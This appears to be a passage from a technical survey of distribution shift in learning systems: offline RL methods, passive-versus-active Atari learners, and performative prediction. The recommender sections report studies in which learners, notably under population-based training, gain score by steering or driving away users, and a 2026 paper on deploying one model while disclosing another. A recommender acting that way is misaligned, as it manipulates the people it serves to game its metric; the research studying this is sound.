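| Random policy | 1.6 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

On the log that combines expert and random actions, behavior cloning copies both, and SAC makes errors on actions missing from the log, while CQL recovers most of the expert's performance. None of the methods learns to walk from random movements alone.

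### Using only logged actions in the targets

A third approach never uses the value of an unseen action. The simplest version replaces the maximum in the target with the value of the next action in the log. But this estimates the value of the policy that collected the data, so choosing the best action by these estimates gives only one step of policy improvement.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found a way to approximate the maximum over logged actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains three networks:

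1. A network V(s) estimates a high expectile of Q(s, a) over the actions that the log contains in state s. An expectile is a kind of average that gives errors above and below it different weights, τ and 1 − τ.
2. A network Q(s, a) learns the target r + γV(s′) with ordinary squared error.
3. A policy clones the logged actions, each with weight exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))), so better-than-usual actions count for more.

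At τ = 0.5 an expectile is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the maximum. If a log contains two actions in a state equally often, with values 0 and 10, the expectile is 10τ, or 9 at τ = 0.9. The method uses a separate network V because a high expectile of the whole target would be raised by lucky transitions as well as by good actions, whereas step 2 averages over the randomness in transitions.

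The expectile also depends on how often the log contains the good action. If the action worth 10 makes up only 10% of the records in that state, the expectile at τ = 0.9 falls from 9 to 5. At 1%, it is about 0.8. A higher τ would raise these values, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that training becomes harder as τ approaches 1. Even in theory, V can't exceed the value of the best policy that uses only logged actions.

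Implicit Q-learning (IQL) can learn a good route from mostly poor data, though it is limited to actions in that data. In a small U-shaped maze, the dataset held one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. A single step of policy improvement, using the values of the policy that collected the data, produced a poor policy because those values fell to nearly zero a short distance from the goal. IQL's values were close to the true optimum.

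A larger test used a simulated four-legged robot in mazes, where few or no logged trips ran from start to goal. Over six of these logs, with a possible total of about 600, cloning scored 100.2, CQL 303.6 and IQL 378.0. Over nine logs of running and hopping, many of which contained near-optimal episodes, cloning only the best tenth of the data scored 666.2, IQL 692.4 and CQL 698.5. So rewards and bootstrapping add little when the log already contains good complete episodes, and help mainly when the policy has to stitch together parts of different episodes.

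All three approaches also assume that the environment stays the same. In *Data Valuation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Abolfazli, Palmer and Kudenko (2022) changed the friction and torso mass in Hopper and Walker2d after collecting the logs. Leading offline methods, including BCQ and CQL, did worse in the changed versions. The logs contained no data from the new conditions, and the agents could not collect any.

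### Offline methods in 2025 and 2026

These remedies are still in regular use. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) adds CQL's penalty to a method for training teams of agents on several tasks from logs. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) uses IQL.

Extrapolation error remains a research problem, and it also occurs outside fixed logs. Kim and Lee address it in agents that learn from a replay buffer, where the current policy may favour actions that the buffer hardly contains. Like BCQ, their method generates candidate actions similar to the stored ones. It also trains the generator to avoid directions in which the stored actions do not vary, because errors grow fastest there. They report stable results on standard simulated robots.

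Other work tries to reduce the performance lost to caution. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines a conservative penalty with targets that use the rewards from several consecutive logged steps, so each target depends less on a single bootstrapped estimate. The learned values are then closer to those of the policy that collected the data, and this closeness itself discourages large departures from the log. Kim and Oh say that their method avoids excessive pessimism and does at least as well as the collecting policy. They report that it consistently beat single-step methods on a standard set of offline tasks.

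An agent can also train on a log and then continue with data it collects itself, which is called offline-to-online learning. In 2021, Kostrikov and colleagues trained agents offline and then let them act for a million steps. On the six maze tasks, IQL's total score rose from 370.1 to 473.7, and CQL's from 151.5 to 231.1. AWAC, which was designed for offline-to-online learning, barely changed, from 107.7 to 108.3.

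Acting in the environment lets the agent test the actions it overrates, but a million steps of this did not always help. In one medium-sized maze, CQL's score fell from 23.0 to 0. On three tasks with a simulated robot hand, CQL's total score fell from 31.5 to 9.9, while IQL's rose from 38.1 to 124.0 and AWAC's from 46.7 to 103.1. Kostrikov and colleagues attribute IQL's gains to its stronger starting policy and its use of weighted cloning, which earlier work had found easier to improve online than other ways of keeping a policy close to the logged data.

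## Two identical Atari agents, one of which chooses the data

An agent that keeps training by acting in its environment gets more data and also influences which data it gets. To isolate the effect of that influence, one can train two learners on exactly the same data and let only one of them act. Fujimoto and colleagues did this with simulated robots, and the learner that never acted failed. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney repeated the comparison on 57 Atari games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), then changed the set-up piece by piece to find the cause.

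### One driver, two learners

The idea comes from a 1963 psychology experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things, but only one animal's movements determined what they saw. Only that animal developed adequate vision.

In the Atari version, both agents are Double DQNs, deep Q-networks trained with double Q-learning. They have the same architecture and learning rule but start from different random weights. The active agent plays the game and trains on batches from its replay buffer. The passive agent trains on the same batches in the same order and contributes no data. A run lasts 200 million steps. After every million steps, each agent plays 500,000 steps by itself to evaluate its skill, and these steps don't affect training.

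Supervised learning gives no reason to expect the two agents to differ. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* that networks trained on the same independent examples from different random starting weights usually end up about equally good.

In most of the Atari games, however, the passive agent did far worse than the active one. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the tandem effect, after the bicycle on which only the front rider steers. They plot learning curves from three runs per game and don't summarize the shortfall in a single number. They also found the effect in small control problems, in miniature versions of Atari games, and with R2D2, a more elaborate agent that gathers data on hundreds of processors.

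After 100 million steps, the two agents' highest-rated actions differed in more than 75% of states, on average over the 57 games. Two programs choosing at random among four actions would also differ in 75% of states. The states came from the active agent's replay buffer, so both networks had trained on states like them. The networks gave similar values to the action the active agent usually took, but their values for the other actions were less closely related. In about 12 games, the passive network increasingly overrated some actions.

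A high rate of disagreement doesn't always mean bad play. Pong has only three actions, and in many states none of them has a lasting consequence, so a player can choose differently and still win. Pong was one of the few games in which the passive agent did well.

### Giving both agents the same targets

Bootstrapping was an obvious possible cause of the passive agent's poorer performance, because the agent's wrong estimates could spread through its targets. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues used the active agent's networks to choose the next action in those targets, to estimate that action's value, or to do both.

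When the active agent's networks supplied the targets for both agents, the two trained on identical inputs and identical targets, and those targets were good enough for the active agent to learn the game. The passive network no longer overestimated action values relative to the active one, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games, and the gap in score shrank only a little. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the tandem effect but does not cause it.

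### Changing the data

When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's, as expected if the trouble lies in actions that the data rarely contain, although the random moves also made it harder for the active agent to learn. Ostrovski and colleagues tested randomness in the game itself with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes ignores the player's choice and repeats the previous action. This made no substantial difference. Sticky actions add noise to the outcomes but no new choices to the data.

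Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive agent learn from a larger replay buffer, but this mostly delayed its falling behind the active agent. Earlier work had trained agents successfully offline on all the data from a full Atari run. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect those agents succeeded because they had more data, with 200 million transitions compared with one million in the standard buffer.

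### A good player that stops playing

In another version, the forked tandem, the passive agent starts as an exact copy of a trained active agent. Ostrovski and colleagues then freeze the active agent's policy and train the copy on the data that policy generates. This looks like the best possible case for passive learning, because the copy already plays well and its data come from the same policy it started with.

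When the copy trained on data from a frozen policy, its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. A passive learner may therefore fail even to keep a skill it already has. The collapse was slower when the researchers froze the replay buffer instead, so that the copy trained on a fixed million transitions from many recent versions of the policy. In a "Groundhog Day" version, the active agent repeatedly trained for a million steps and then returned to its earlier weights. The copy did better in this version than with a frozen policy, but not clearly better than with a frozen buffer.

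The maximum in Q-learning's targets might still have been causing the failure, so the researchers also removed it. They trained the copy to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. These labels are real outcomes rather than bootstrapped estimates, and the policy that produces the data never changes, so this is ordinary supervised learning. The copy's prediction error on the data fell as it should, but its play still collapsed. A network trained the same way from random weights also predicted well but never played better than chance.

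An invented example shows how a network with low prediction error can still play badly. Suppose a game has ten actions, and the frozen policy picks its favourite 99% of the time and a random action otherwise. In any given state, the favourite then makes up 99.1% of the records and each other action 0.1%. About three quarters of batches of 32 transitions contain only favourite actions. Suppose also that the favourite is worth 10 and the others 9, but the network values one of the others at 11. This mistake adds only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004 to the average squared error, so training barely corrects it. But a player that takes the highest-rated action will choose the wrong one every time it reaches that state.

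### What the network contributes

A neural network uses the same weights to compute the values of all actions, so training on common actions can disturb the values of rare ones, which could not happen with a separate table entry for every action in every state. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore varied the network and how they trained it.

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| A better optimiser (Adam) for both agents | Both scored higher, but the gap remained |
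| More training updates per batch of new data | Worse |
| Copying the active network's values for all actions | Gap much smaller, and closed in some games |
| Sharing the active network's lower layers | The more layers shared, the better the score |
| Training only the last of five layers passively | About as good as the active agent |

The second row rules out insufficient training as the cause. In the third row, the passive network receives a target for every action, including those the active agent did not take. The last two rows suggest that the effect depends on how much of the network is free to generalise in its own way. The evidence on network size is unclear because the paper's main text reports a smaller gap for wider networks and a larger gap for deeper ones, while its appendix reports the opposite.

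Ostrovski and colleagues favour an explanation that involves both the data and the network. A flexible network trained on data that cover only a narrow range of actions assigns wrong values to the rare ones, and the player then acts on those values. They conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless something such as strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the network or policy from straying) stabilises it. The evidence for this broad claim is limited, because most of their variations used only four games and one family of agents. The claim fits the results of BCQ, CQL and IQL, which all add a restraint of this kind.

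*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) partially explains how the collapse starts. In deep Q-learning, a single update on 32 transitions can change the preferred action in a significant share of all states. An agent that is playing soon finds out which of these changes were mistakes, but a passive copy does not. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) repeated the tandem and forked experiments on Atari, and the passive agent again did worse. Its network also lost rank, meaning its internal features became less varied. A strong penalty on rank loss kept the features varied but prevented the network from learning useful ones.

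### How acting corrects an overrated action

The active agent has the same kind of network and makes the same kind of mistake, but it gets corrective feedback. Suppose two actions are truly worth 5 and 4, and the agent rates them at 5 and 7. It picks the second action, receives 4 and moves its estimate halfway toward that value, from 7 to 5.5. It picks the action again, and the estimate falls to 4.75. The first action now looks better, so the agent switches to it.

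A passive agent with the same mistaken estimates would not correct them if the active agent's estimates were right, because the data would then contain almost no examples of the second action.

Corrective feedback only lowers estimates that are too high. Ostrovski and colleagues note that estimates that are too low need exploration.

### When acting does not correct the error

In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) argue that even an agent that gathers its own data may not get corrective feedback. The process described above works when each action ends the episode, because the reward is then the true value. With bootstrapping, the target can be wrong, and repeating the action then moves the agent's estimate closer to the wrong value.

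Their example is a tree of seven states. Each episode starts at the root, goes left or right to one of two middle states, and goes left or right again to one of four end states, where the agent receives its reward. An agent that chooses left and right equally often visits each end state a quarter as often as the root. But the values at the root depend on those in the middle, which depend on those at the end, so errors begin at the end states, where the agent has the least training data.

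With a table of values, occasional visits to the end states would be enough to learn them correctly. But the network in the example cannot fully separate the states, so an update in one state also changes the values in others. The frequent updates near the root use wrong targets, and they spoil correct values at the end states. If training starts with the end states and works backwards, the same network learns the right values in a few rounds.

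To measure the problem, Kumar and colleagues defined the value error after training round k as

E_k = E₍(s, a)∼d_πₖ₎ [ | Q_k(s, a) − Q*(s, a) | ]

where Q* is the true value under the best policy, and the average runs over the states and actions that the current policy visits. They computed it in small problems where Q* is known and gave the learner every possible transition, so a lack of exploration could not explain a failure. In a one-step problem, the error fell in the places the agent visited, until about round 25, when training had converged. With bootstrapping, it often rose in the places the agent visited most. In some runs it settled well above zero, although the network could have represented the right values. In others, an agent that was already close to the best possible score got worse again.

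They also proved that in some specially built problems with two actions and 2^H states, Q-learning on the agent's own data needs at least on the order of γ^(−H) training rounds, which grows exponentially with H. At γ = 0.9, γ^(−H) is 2.9 for H = 10 but about 38,000 for H = 100. At γ = 0.99 and H = 100, it is 2.7. This bound is therefore large only when H is large compared with 1/(1 − γ).

### Giving less weight to doubtful targets

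The remedy in *DisCor* is to leave the agent's behaviour alone and change how much each stored transition counts. Ideally, training would favour transitions that bring the estimates closer to Q*, but Q* is unknown. The method therefore trains another network to estimate the accumulated error Δ of each value. This estimate adds the latest training error for an action to the discounted error of the action that follows it. Each transition then receives a weight proportional to

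exp( −γ · Δ(s′, a′) / τ )

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and τ sets how strongly doubt counts. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 5, a transition whose target is error-free gets weight 1, and one whose target may be off by 10 gets 0.17. In the tree, the end states would count most at first because their targets are actual rewards. The middle states would gain weight as the end states' values improved.

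Kumar and colleagues added these weights to SAC and trained it on ten simulated robot-arm tasks at once. Its success rate was 50% higher than ordinary SAC's, and after 500,000 steps it had made progress on seven tasks, compared with three for ordinary SAC. The gain was small on standard simulated robot tasks, which SAC already handles well. Another common scheme, which replays the transitions with the largest errors most often, did poorly on the robot-arm tasks. A large error can come from a bad target, and replaying that transition spreads the mistake.

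Reweighting can't add transitions that the agent never collected. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), the researchers' own account of the work, mentions earlier experiments in which Q-learning seemed to do best on data spread evenly over all states and actions. An agent can collect such data only by visiting every state and trying every action there.

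The two research groups seem to disagree about bootstrapping because they studied different failures. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agent fails even without bootstrapping, because nobody tests the actions it overrates. Kumar and colleagues' agent tests the actions it overrates, but bootstrapping can still give it wrong training targets. Acting removes the errors that come from untested actions, but not those that bootstrapping carries back from rarely visited states.

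### Later versions of the experiment

Chen and colleagues ran the tandem experiment on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on episodes generated by that model. A world model is a network that predicts what each action will lead to. On 31 tasks with simulated robots and small games, the passive agents generally did worse than the active one, although one might expect a world model to help an agent cope with another agent's data, since the environment works the same way for both.

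In a simple maze where the agent steers a point from one corner to the opposite one, only the active agent reached the goal. Half of the positions along its path appeared at least 650 times in the training data, compared with at least 37 times for the tandem agent. Both agents learned from the same data, but the tandem agent's own policy led it to positions that were rare in that data. The world model predicted badly there, which led to further bad moves.

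Copying the active agent's world model into the tandem agent at every training step did not reliably close the gap between them. The gap nearly disappeared in one hopping task but remained large for a four-legged robot, so the policy must cause part of it.

A passive agent with access to all the data from the start sometimes learned faster at first than the active agent, because it saw the successful episodes early. In a miniature version of Space Invaders, it solved the game without collecting any data itself.

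The tandem problem also arises in a common exploration method, which trains an ensemble of agents that take turns playing and share all their data. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) found that individual members of ten-agent ensembles did worse than a single agent with the same total amount of data. This happened in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated robot tasks. Letting the members vote on each action often made up for the loss, which may be why earlier work had overlooked it.

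To test whether the shared data were the cause, Lin and colleagues trained two agents on the same batches but had one play 90% of the episodes and the other 10%. The agent that played 10% did significantly worse, by about as much as an ensemble member trails a single agent. The variety of the data can't explain this difference, because both agents learned from the same data. Lin and colleagues think variety probably helps, because the ensemble members learned from more varied data than the agent that played 10% and outperformed it.

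### How much of its own data a learner needs

All three groups also let the passive learner gather part of its data.

| Experiment | Share of own data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrovski and colleagues, four Atari games | 10–20% | Gap much smaller |
| | 50% | Gap gone |
| Lin and colleagues, 55 Atari games | 10% | Still well behind |
| Chen and colleagues, 31 robot tasks and small games | 10%, at regular intervals | About as good as the active agent |
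| | 5.67% on average, when needed | About the same as with 10% |

In the last row, the agent compared its world model's error on its own episodes with the error on the stored data every 5,000 steps. If the first was more than 1.35 times the second, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. Data from an agent that explored for its own sake also helped the passive learners, although purely exploratory data worked poorly for difficult tasks. Training only on the later, more skilful half of the active agent's data made the passive learners worse.

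*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found almost no tandem effect in an experiment with language models. It trained a model on its own fresh outputs, recorded those outputs, and then trained a second copy on the recording. The copy had the same starting weights and saw the data in the same order, so it should have made exactly the same updates, and the recording was in effect its own data. Its training statistics matched the first model's to about 0.1%, and it performed about as well. The paper attributes the small differences to numerical randomness in the hardware. Chen and colleagues found that even slight differences in the tandem agent's starting weights were enough to make it do worse than the active agent.

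A passive learner does worse, then, because its data are suited to correcting another agent's mistakes. An active agent's data shift whenever its policy changes, which breaks the i.i.d. assumption, but they shift towards the actions it currently overrates, so they are more useful to that agent than to its twin. Self-induced shift harms a learner when it leads to states the learner can't learn from, as with the cloned drivers, and helps when the learner can train on the data it collects there.

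*RECALL* (2026) reports a similar advantage in robotics when people supply the data. A robot model improved more from extra demonstrations that began in states where it was uncertain than from the same amount of data from the usual starting positions of the same tasks (p = 0.0001 with one method of detecting uncertainty, and a similar trend with another). The demonstrations from uncertain states also contain a person's corrections, which the Atari agents never had.

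## Recommenders that change the users they learn from

A news site's recommender predicts which article each visitor will click, and the site scores it by how often it is right. The score can rise because the program learns the visitors' tastes, or because the visitors become easier to predict. Those with unusual tastes leave, and those who stay acquire a taste for whatever the site keeps showing them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for such changes. Here the shift happens through people, and this loop is the slowest of those described at the start.

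### Causing a shift and gaining from it

When a collision warning device works, it makes its own predictions false by helping drivers avoid the crash, as its designers intended. The news site's owners wanted better predictions about the readers they already had, but the accuracy score can also rise because the readership has changed.

Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish between causing a shift and having an incentive to cause one. They call an incentive present if behaviour that causes the shift would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

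If some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive away those who are harder to predict. Training a recommender on each click separately hides this incentive because the recommender isn't rewarded for its effect on tomorrow's audience, although it may still drive readers away by accident. Developers who don't know what is hiding an incentive may reveal it by making a seemingly harmless change to the training method.

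### A game against one's own last move

To check which training methods do this, Krueger and colleagues built a very small test. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects averages −1/2, and one that always cooperates averages 0. With the discount factor set to 0, training should maximise only the current reward, so the agent should always defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test because it gives up current reward to improve its future situation, which in a recommender would be the audience.

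In a supervised version, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean 0, under squared loss. Predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected loss at the current step. But if the second prediction exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss, but it lowers the next step's expected loss by 1 if the first number normally has a variance of 1.

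Simple learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusts the learning process. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed, even though the reward and the discount factor had not changed.

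This is partly because the outer loop judges learners after several steps, by which time the cooperators have received the benefit of cooperating. The researchers tested this by replacing population-based training with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which they set to maximise the total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

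However, population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too. A steady cooperator therefore scores 0, while a steady defector scores −1/2, so copying the agents with the best latest score spreads cooperation.

### Q-learning and rotated learners

The same correlation can mislead an agent that has no outer loop. Suppose a log contains 1,000 steps from a period when the agent cooperated 95% of the time and 1,000 from a period when it defected 95% of the time. Most actions of each kind in the log follow another of the same kind. The average reward is about −0.10 for cooperating and −0.41 for defecting, so cooperation looks better even though defecting gives 1/2 more reward in every situation.

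Krueger and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0 that acted randomly 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and it behaved the same way in longer runs of 50,000 steps. But this happened only when the agent started with one invented memory of a bad defection and with "cooperate" as its previous move. Without that start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it is weak evidence that Q-learning often goes wrong in this way.

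The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates improves the next learner's situation instead of its own, so selection no longer favours cooperation. In both tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the simple learners. The main exception was a population of ten with one-step intervals, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning agent came to cooperate most of the time.

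### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step:

1. The simulator draws a user, choosing loyal types more often.
2. The recommender, a small network trained to predict the user's click, puts one type of article at the top.
3. The user clicks an article according to their interests.
4. That user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that type of article grows slightly.

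The last step represents two effects that the researchers take from studies of people: readers choose sources that suit them, and repeated exposure to a claim makes it more believable.

One experiment compared 20 learners trained separately with 20 learners under population-based training, which copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. In 20 matched trials, copying improved prediction accuracy sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and increased the total change in interests. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

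Some of this could be a side effect of better predictions, so the researchers also compared learners at equal accuracy. Users had changed more under population-based training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners could exploit the effect. The pattern held when the audience began as an even mix and loyalty changed faster than interests.

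Context swapping did not help here. The 20 simulated audiences drifted apart, so moving a learner to another audience gave it a different task. Swapping mostly slowed learning in the separately trained group and barely changed the shift under population-based training. The experiment can't show how large such effects are on a real site, because the researchers built the shift into the simulator.

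### Models that fit the data they produce

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) study the same feedback without asking whether the learner exploits it. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their main device is the distribution map D(θ), which assigns to each model, with parameters θ, the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The loss that matters in practice is then

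PR(θ) = E₍z∼D(θ)₎ [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

where z is an example, such as a user and a click, and ℓ is the loss. They call PR the performative risk. As with the cost J(π) of a policy, the thing one is choosing appears twice, in the loss and in the distribution.

When a model's use changes the data, "the best model" can mean two things. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data it would itself produce. With a fixed dataset, the two definitions are equivalent.

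### Two kinds of video

An example from Perdomo and colleagues, which they describe as a biased coin, shows how the two can differ. Applied to a video platform, let X be +1 for a video of a kind the user tends to like and −1 for any other, and let Y be 1 if the user watches it. The platform predicts a viewing probability of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is

P(Y = 1 | X) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the user's own taste. The ε term appears because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them more. Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25.

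With squared loss, retraining sets the prediction equal to the observed viewing rate, which means θ_new = μ + ε·θ_old. Starting from 0, the successive models are 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and 0.2656. They approach the point where retraining changes nothing:

θ = μ / (1 − ε) = 0.2 / 0.75 ≈ 0.267

To find the optimum, one adds up the loss a model incurs in use. The randomness of viewing contributes 1/4 − (μ + εθ)². The gap between the prediction and the true rate contributes (μ + εθ − θ)². The sum is

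PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The following table compares three models, giving the viewing rates for videos of the kind the user likes.

| Model | Predicted viewing | Actual viewing in use | Loss on the stable model's data | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.183 | 0.190 |
| θ = 0.267 (stable) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 | 0.179 |
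| θ = 0.4 (optimal) | 90% | 80% | 0.197 | 0.170 |

An analyst who has only the stable model's data would reject the optimal model, because it has a higher loss on those data than the stable model does. More data of the same kind would only confirm this. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare a stable point to an echo chamber in their survey, *Performative Prediction*. Even if someone deployed the optimal model, θ = 0.4, retraining would replace it with 0.3, then 0.275, and eventually return to 0.267.

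The optimal model has a lower loss than the stable one because users behave more predictably under it. Its predicted probabilities are less accurate, since it predicts 90% and users watch 80% of the time, but an 80% viewing rate is easier to predict than 76.7%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this mechanism steering, as opposed to learning. Changing from the stable to the optimal model raises the loss on existing data by 0.018, while steering lowers the loss by 0.027. The optimum is therefore better only by the platform's loss, and a learner that reached it would be acting on the kind of incentive that Krueger and colleagues describe. Ordinary retraining hides this incentive because it treats the latest data as given.

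Steering can bring a much larger gain if one model influences people and another makes the predictions. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, 2026) study institutions that disclose one model and use another, such as a bank that publishes simplified lending criteria. In the video example, the platform could choose what to display with θ = 1 and predict viewing with θ = 0.45. Users would then watch 95% of one kind of video and 5% of the other, and the loss would fall to 0.0475.

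### When retraining settles

Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does, and that the stable model is unique, if

ε < γ / β

The three constants measure how the data and the loss respond to changes:

- ε limits how far the distribution of data moves when the parameters change by one unit.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor.)
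- β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.25 in the video example. Under similar conditions on the loss, stable and optimal models are also close together, with a distance proportional to ε/γ.

The curvature is essential because, with a loss that is linear in θ, the best model lies at one end of the allowed range, and a tiny change in the data can move it to the other end. Retraining can then jump back and forth forever, however weakly the model influences the data.

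Thresholds cause a similar problem. Suppose a school helps students only if a model predicts they will fail, and students graduate if and only if they get help. After a prediction of failure, everyone graduates, so retraining produces a prediction of success. The school then withdraws its help, everyone fails, and the cycle repeats, so no stable model exists. The real effect is milder, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a study of Wisconsin public schools that found a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff for extra help.

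According to Farina and Perdomo, Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2026 that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard in general once εβ/γ is clearly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding an equilibrium in a game, and nobody knows an efficient method for its hardest problems.

### Stability from a mixture of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the learner choose at random among several models, so that each user gets one of them. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. They prove that any no-regret online algorithm, the kind of learner Ross and colleagues used to analyse DAgger, can be used to find a stable mixture. The result holds for any distribution map, including one with abrupt thresholds.

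The proof relies on the learner committing to a model in each round before receiving data that may depend on that model. A no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees the learner's choice before choosing a loss, so it also holds when a population reacts to predictions. After T rounds, the average loss of the models used exceeds that of the best single model on the same data by at most the regret divided by T. A uniform mixture of the T models is therefore nearly stable.

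Retraining on all past data, as DAgger does, is such an algorithm if the loss is strongly curved. The excess loss then shrinks in proportion to (log T + 1)/T, which is 0.056 after 100 models and 0.008 after 1,000. In the school example, the model predicts the average of all past outcomes, so its prediction approaches 1/2 and the cycle between certain success and certain failure dies out. For losses without that curvature, gradient descent still works, but the excess shrinks only as 1/√T.

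### The number of deployments

Each of those models has to be deployed before its data can be collected. A large platform may gather hundreds of thousands of examples a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number of releases by repeatedly cutting away part of the space of possible models. Their method needs about d·log(1/ε) releases, where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted excess loss.

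For ten parameters and an excess of 0.001, this comes to about 70 releases, or around two years at a few dozen a year. The bound for retraining on all past data is about 10,000 releases. Both figures leave out constants, and the first also leaves out smaller logarithmic factors. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better when the permitted excess is smaller than 1/d.

The saving disappears for large models, since a million parameters would require millions of releases. The bound for gradient descent does not contain d explicitly, so it may be better in that case. Both results assume a convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

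When εβ/γ is at most 1, where ε is again the sensitivity of the data, a single model can replace the mixture if its parameters are the average of those in the mixture. This requires the mixture to meet a slightly stricter condition, which the cutting method ensures.

### Strong influence and stable signals

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when a model's influence is too strong for the original theorem. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video. Actual watch time is the video's quality plus b times the prediction, where b is the strength of the feedback. Retraining includes a penalty δ on large predictions, which gives

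new prediction = (quality + b · old prediction) / (1 + δ)

With b = 2 and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 4, they converge to a third of each video's quality, which is the wrong scale but puts the videos in the right order. The unpenalised problem also has a stable point, where every prediction is the negative of the quality and the best video therefore ranks last. Those predictions would still match the data, so stability alone is weak evidence that a model is good.

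The order can also change if feedback is stronger for some videos than for others. With δ = 4, a video of quality 1 and no feedback gets a prediction of 0.2, while a video of quality 0.8 with b = 2 gets 0.27.

Hardt also shows that a platform can calculate the strength of the feedback from two rounds of retraining. In the earlier example, the models 0, 0.2 and 0.25 change by 0.2 and then by 0.05, and the ratio of the changes is 0.25, which equals ε. The user's own taste is then 0.2 − 0.25 × 0 = 0.2, and the stable point is 0.267. The taste and ε also give the optimum of 0.4, so the platform can find the better model from its retraining history, though not from the stable model's data. The calculation requires the response to have this linear form and to stay the same between rounds.

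### What reinforcement learning adds

Perdomo and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning fits their framework, with the policy as the model and the states and actions it produces as the data. Repeated retraining then means collecting a batch of data with one policy, finding the best policy for that batch offline, and repeating the process with the new policy.

Retraining fits the model to the data and ignores the model's effect on the data, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent's objective includes both. An agent choosing θ in the video example, with a reward for low loss, could try 0.4, find that the loss was lower than at 0.267, and keep it. Methods that aim for the performative optimum do something similar, and some of them use REINFORCE. They also face the problem of exploration, because they need information that the current model's data do not contain. Kehrenberg,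 Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that one can check that a model is stable from its own data, but checking that it is optimal means comparing it with every other model, each evaluated on the data it would produce.

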